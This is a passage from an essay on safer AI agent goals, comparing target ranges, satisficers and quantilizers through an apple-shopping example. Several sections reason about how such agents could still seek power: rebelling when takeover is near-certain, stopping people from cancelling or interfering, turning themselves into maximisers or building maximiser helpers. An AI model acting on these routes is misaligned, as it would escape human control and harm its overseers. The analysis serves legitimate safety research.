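A target range can limit how many apples an agent brings home without limiting what it does to make sure the number is right. Suppose an agent maximises the probability that the total is between two and three. It has brought home three apples and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it miscounted. A second count reduces this to 1 in 10,000 and a third to 1 in 100,000, so each count is worth making. Locking the kitchen is also worthwhile, in case somebody eats the apples.

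Bostrom's objection is therefore correct for an agent that maximises its probability of being in range. The designer can penalise the agent for effort. If the penalty for each count equals the value of a 1 in 100,000 increase in that probability, the agent stops after two recounts, because a third would add only 0.9 in 100,000. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort that could do harm, so the designer again has to list everything that matters.

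A range for the average doesn't create this incentive. With a small chance of a miscount, the expected total is still close to three, so an agent that aims for 2.5 can easily tolerate such errors. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives a similar example, in which an agent that aims for an average of nine paperclips is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten.

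However, a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the same agent would also accept a tiny chance of an enormous number of apples. A one-in-a-million chance of 2.5 million apples averages 2.5, which is in the household's range. The reader suggested capping the total of each run before averaging, so that a million apples count as no more than three. The gamble's average is then almost zero. But if the agent maximises the capped average, it again has a reason to make failure less and less likely.

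The designer can avoid both problems by requiring the actual total to be in the range with probability at least 0.95. The agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of its three apples has met this goal and may stop. It may also carry on counting, because the plan with the highest probability of success also meets the requirement. An upper limit on the probability would rule that plan out, but it could make the agent spoil some of its own trips, as described earlier. A better remedy is a selection criterion that favours plans that are mild or use few resources, but mild plans must still be able to reach the required probability. If honest shopping succeeds with probability 0.9, for example, an agent required to reach 0.95 has to do something an honest shopper would not.

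The same issue arises in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is about whether AI systems would rebel against people. It considers an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over. This AI values the attempt as much as a guaranteed half of the universe, so it would cooperate only if offered more than that. An agent that needs only three apples does not gain from controlling the universe. If cooperating gets it the apples 99.9 per cent of the time and rebelling works half the time, cooperating is the better plan, even if the agent maximises its probability of success.

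This changes if rebellion becomes safe for the agent. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems what they want when it costs little, but warns that there would still be a high risk of them taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. The apple example suggests one reason. If taking over succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time, and this was slightly better than the odds from cooperation, an agent that maximises its probability of success would take over, while an agent that required only a 95 per cent probability would not need to.

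### Becoming a maximiser, or building one

Armstrong's main argument is that an agent that can modify itself may reach a required minimum expected utility by turning itself into a maximiser. This works because a maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as any other agent with the same abilities. If rewriting its own code is easier than working out a plan, this may be the first acceptable solution the agent finds. It can happen even if the agent has no preference for being a maximiser, as long as nothing rules the change out.

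A reader of the post invented a game show in which the agent can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximiser. A contestant needs nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them, she gets ten. A contestant who accepts the first satisfactory offer takes the nine and averages 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she refuses the nine and averages exactly nine.

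The running target described earlier solves this without any rewriting. Before the toss, the feasible range is 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top. After a win, the feasible range is 9 to 10, and the procedure moves the target to the top of that range, 10, so the contestant refuses the nine paperclips. She acts as a maximiser in this game because her target is the highest feasible average. With a target of 8.7, she would accept the nine paperclips 60 per cent of the time.

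Armstrong returned to the question in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), which describes an agent that keeps its expected utility between two bounds. This is the same goal as a target range for the average. The agent won't generally turn itself into a maximiser, because its expected utility might then exceed the upper bound, as it would on the shopping trip with a range of 2 to 3.

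Whether an agent has to maximise depends on where the target range lies. In Armstrong's illustration, the agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and picks one. Picking at random averages 1/2, and always picking the higher number averages 2/3. If the range is a narrow band around 2/3, the agent has to maximise despite the upper bound. Armstrong also describes a policy that matches no natural form of maximisation, in which the agent picks the higher number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise picks at random. He calculates its average as 19/48, which is too low because the policy can't average less than random choice. The correct average is 25/48, since the higher number averages 5/6, not 1/3, when both are above 1/2.

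An agent can still create a maximiser some of the time. If it turns itself into one with probability 5/12 and otherwise stays at home, it averages 2.5 apples. The more apples a maximiser would collect, the less often a single agent may create one, because the average must not exceed the upper bound of three. If the maximiser would collect a billion apples, the agent may create it with a probability of at most three in a billion.

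The upper bound protects only against maximisers of the same metric, and only while that metric is being measured. One reader of Armstrong's first post worried about an agent that builds a helper to gather resources, reaches its goal and leaves the helper running. If the run ends when the apples reach the kitchen, anything the helper collects afterwards doesn't count. A helper that maximises money, or the certainty of getting exactly three apples, also doesn't break the upper bound.

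SatisfIA assumes that designers write the decision procedure into the agent's code rather than letting it emerge from training. This may prevent the agent from rewriting itself, but it doesn't prevent the agent from building another agent that maximises. The project mentions a further rule, that the agent must not cause other agents to maximise, but treats it as outside its present scope.

A maximiser can also be in charge from the start. Dima and colleagues suggest that a system that maximises an overall objective could divide its work into subtasks and give each lower-level planner a target set. Each of these planners would then stay within its target set, while the system as a whole still maximised its objective.

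One might try to prevent this by requiring the expected total to stay in range at every later moment. Armstrong reports that he tried to design such an agent and couldn't get it to work. Once its expected utility is high enough, the agent can keep it there by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it then learns nothing that would lower its estimate. For example, a shopper who takes the bus and expects 2.5 apples could keep that estimate by not checking whether the bus has arrived.

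### Power-seeking as a matter of counting

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that this tendency isn't specific to maximisers, so giving an agent a target range instead of a quantity to maximise may not remove it.

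One example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order. Of the six possible orders, only two give the ghost a value of 10, and a maximiser goes to the ghost only in those two. It survives in the other four because two of the three outcomes leave the player alive.

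The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B. It applies to a decision rule if, for every goal that makes the agent favour A:

1. n different rearrangements of the goal each make it favour B instead.
2. The rearranged goals are all goals that the agent could have.
3. No two rearrangements produce the same goal, even if they start from different goals that favour A.

In that case, in every family of goals that are rearrangements of one another, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because swapping the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's turns any goal that sends the player to the ghost into one that sends the player to that fruit instead.

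Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers, which pick at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold, also have this tendency. They prove the same for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Both results require B to contain n copies of A, meaning that swapping some outcomes turns A into a part of B and leaves the agent with the same set of options overall.

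This theorem also covers agents with an upper limit on the values they accept. An agent that accepts only values between 4 and 6 picks whichever outcome is worth 5. The ghost is worth 5 in two of the six orders, so this agent dies exactly as often as the maximiser does.

Heitzig answered this objection in a reply to a reader. He had seen an earlier statement of the claim about all rules based on expected utility, but no proof, and he suspected it relied on a counting argument that assumed the agent chose uniformly at random among acceptable plans. Turner and Tadepalli's paper contains a proof that doesn't assume a uniform choice. But the proof assumes that only expected utilities affect the choice, which isn't true of Heitzig's proposal. His selection criteria also include other properties of an action, such as how much disorder it makes possible. Swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't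 change these properties, so the agent's choice won't necessarily change to match the swap.

The theorem therefore covers an agent that picks its candidate actions at random from those that fit the target, but it may not cover one that uses a good safety criterion. Heitzig wanted such criteria to measure the agent's power, but measuring it by counting the states the agent could reach may take too long in a large model. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* measures people's power instead, and accounts for their limited rationality and what they know about the AI's actions.

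The tendency in the theorem comes from the number of outcomes that require survival. Averaged over all six orders, the maximiser, the satisficer and the agent with the range each go to the ghost a third of the time, as would a player who picked an outcome at random. In an online exchange about these theorems, Jannes Elstner and another commenter agreed that Turner's results concern a collection of agents or goals and don't prove that any given agent is likely to seek power.

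In his post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner also criticises the 2021 paper for treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. This criticism matters less for planning agents, because their designers write the goal into the program.

For a single household, looking at the actual goal is more useful than looking at all its rearrangements. An agent switched off on the way to the market brings home no apples. Suppose the household cancels half of all trips. If the agent sets out on foot, its feasible range is then 1.5 to 3 apples instead of 3 to 6. It can still meet a target average of 2 to 3 if it buys six apples on at least a third of the trips that go ahead. But if the target were 3.5 to 4, it could succeed only by preventing the household from cancelling. The designer could count a cancelled trip as a success, but getting the household to cancel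 would then be an easy way to meet the target.

### Everything the range leaves out

A shopper with a target of two to three apples can meet it by robbing the stall. The metric counts only apples, so it isn't affected by the robbery or anything else that nobody thought to measure. A range removes one reason to cause side effects, the pursuit of more apples, but it doesn't rule those side effects out.

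Even a small target can require drastic measures, and what counts as small depends on the task. A reader of SatisfIA's posts gave the example of an agent that should make a few trillion paperclips and no more. People would want to stop it, and the surest way to finish might be to take away their ability to interfere. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and replied that the system should reject such a task. He suggested that for the most powerful systems, some form of human jury should approve plans before the system carries them out. This safeguard would be separate from the target range.

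A designer can also add metrics for money, noise, damage and so on, each with a range. One of Armstrong's readers argued that this helps even with things the designer forgot. People care about hundreds of things, many of them connected, so an agent that must meet many targets will find it hard to neglect something else completely. Armstrong replied that several thresholds amount to one, since the agent can require the smallest surplus over all thresholds to be positive on average. That is stricter than requiring each surplus to be positive on average. If a coin toss decides which of two quantities ends 2 above its threshold and which ends 1 below, each has an average surplus of 0.5, but the smallest surplus is always −1.

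The reader's argument is plausible, but extra limits can also make things worse. If apples cost a euro each and the household adds a one-euro spending limit, buying three apples is no longer acceptable, but stealing them still is.

For quantities that the designer does measure, an upper limit on the average gives some protection against extreme results if the quantity can't be negative. If an agent brings home at most 3 apples on average, the probability that it brings home 30 or more is at most one in ten, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above 3. If average damage is limited to 5 euros, the probability of damage of 50,000 euros or more is at most one in 10,000. The limit gives no such protection for a quantity that can move in both directions, like the global temperature in the earlier example.

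### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the ways human shoppers run an errand. It ranks these by the number of apples, keeps only the top fraction q, and draws from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the shoppers, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

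The quantilizer limits harm that nobody has measured. Since it discards all but a fraction q of the distribution, the probability of each remaining action rises by a factor of at most 1/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the base distribution.

Suppose one shopper in 10,000 causes damage of 50,000 euros and the others cause none, so the average damage is 5 euros. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average damage is at most 50 euros. It reaches that limit if the harmful way of shopping is among the top tenth, in which case the quantilizer picks it once in 1,000 trips. If the harmful way also brings home the most apples, a maximiser picks it every time and causes 50,000 euros of damage per trip. The quantilizer's limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the damage is, whereas a target set limits only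 the harms that have a metric.

The bound depends on the base distribution and on the number of decisions. If ordinary shoppers already cause great harm, limiting the agent to ten times that harm does not make it safe. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps with q = 0.5, the probability of a particular sequence of events can rise by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this growth, but there may be far too many plans to rank. Turner and Tadepalli's result on power-seeking also covers quantilizers, but they prove it for a base distribution in which all options are equally likely, which does not describe shoppers' habits.

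A quantilizer, for its part, offers no guarantee that the task will come out as the household wants. Suppose 30 per cent of shoppers bring home nothing, 50 per cent bring three apples and 20 per cent bring six:

| Fraction kept | Average number of apples | Largest possible increase in unmeasured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6 | 10 times |
| Top 50% | 4.2 | 2 times |
| Top 90% | 3 | 1.1 times |
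| All | 2.7 | none |

To average between 2 and 3 apples, the quantilizer has to keep at least 90 per cent of the distribution, so it does little more than imitate the shoppers. At 90 per cent, it still brings home nothing about two times in nine. A planner with a target range can get three apples every time, but there is no limit on the unmeasured harm it could do.

A designer can combine the two. The agent then imitates a random shopper from those who bring home two or three apples, instead of from those who bring the most. Half of all shoppers qualify, so the same proof shows that every unmeasured cost at most doubles. In the damage example, this limits the average damage to 10 euros. If a copied plan always has the same result as the original, the agent also comes home with three apples on every trip. Dima and colleagues' criterion of staying close to a default policy serves a similar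 purpose, but they use it in a random choice among candidates, which gives no such bound.

Combining a target range with imitation of people works only for tasks that people already do in an acceptable way reasonably often. If only one shopper in 1,000 brought home two or three apples, unmeasured harm could be 1,000 times as high as usual. For a task that nobody has ever done, such as restoring a climate, the agent has no one to imitate.
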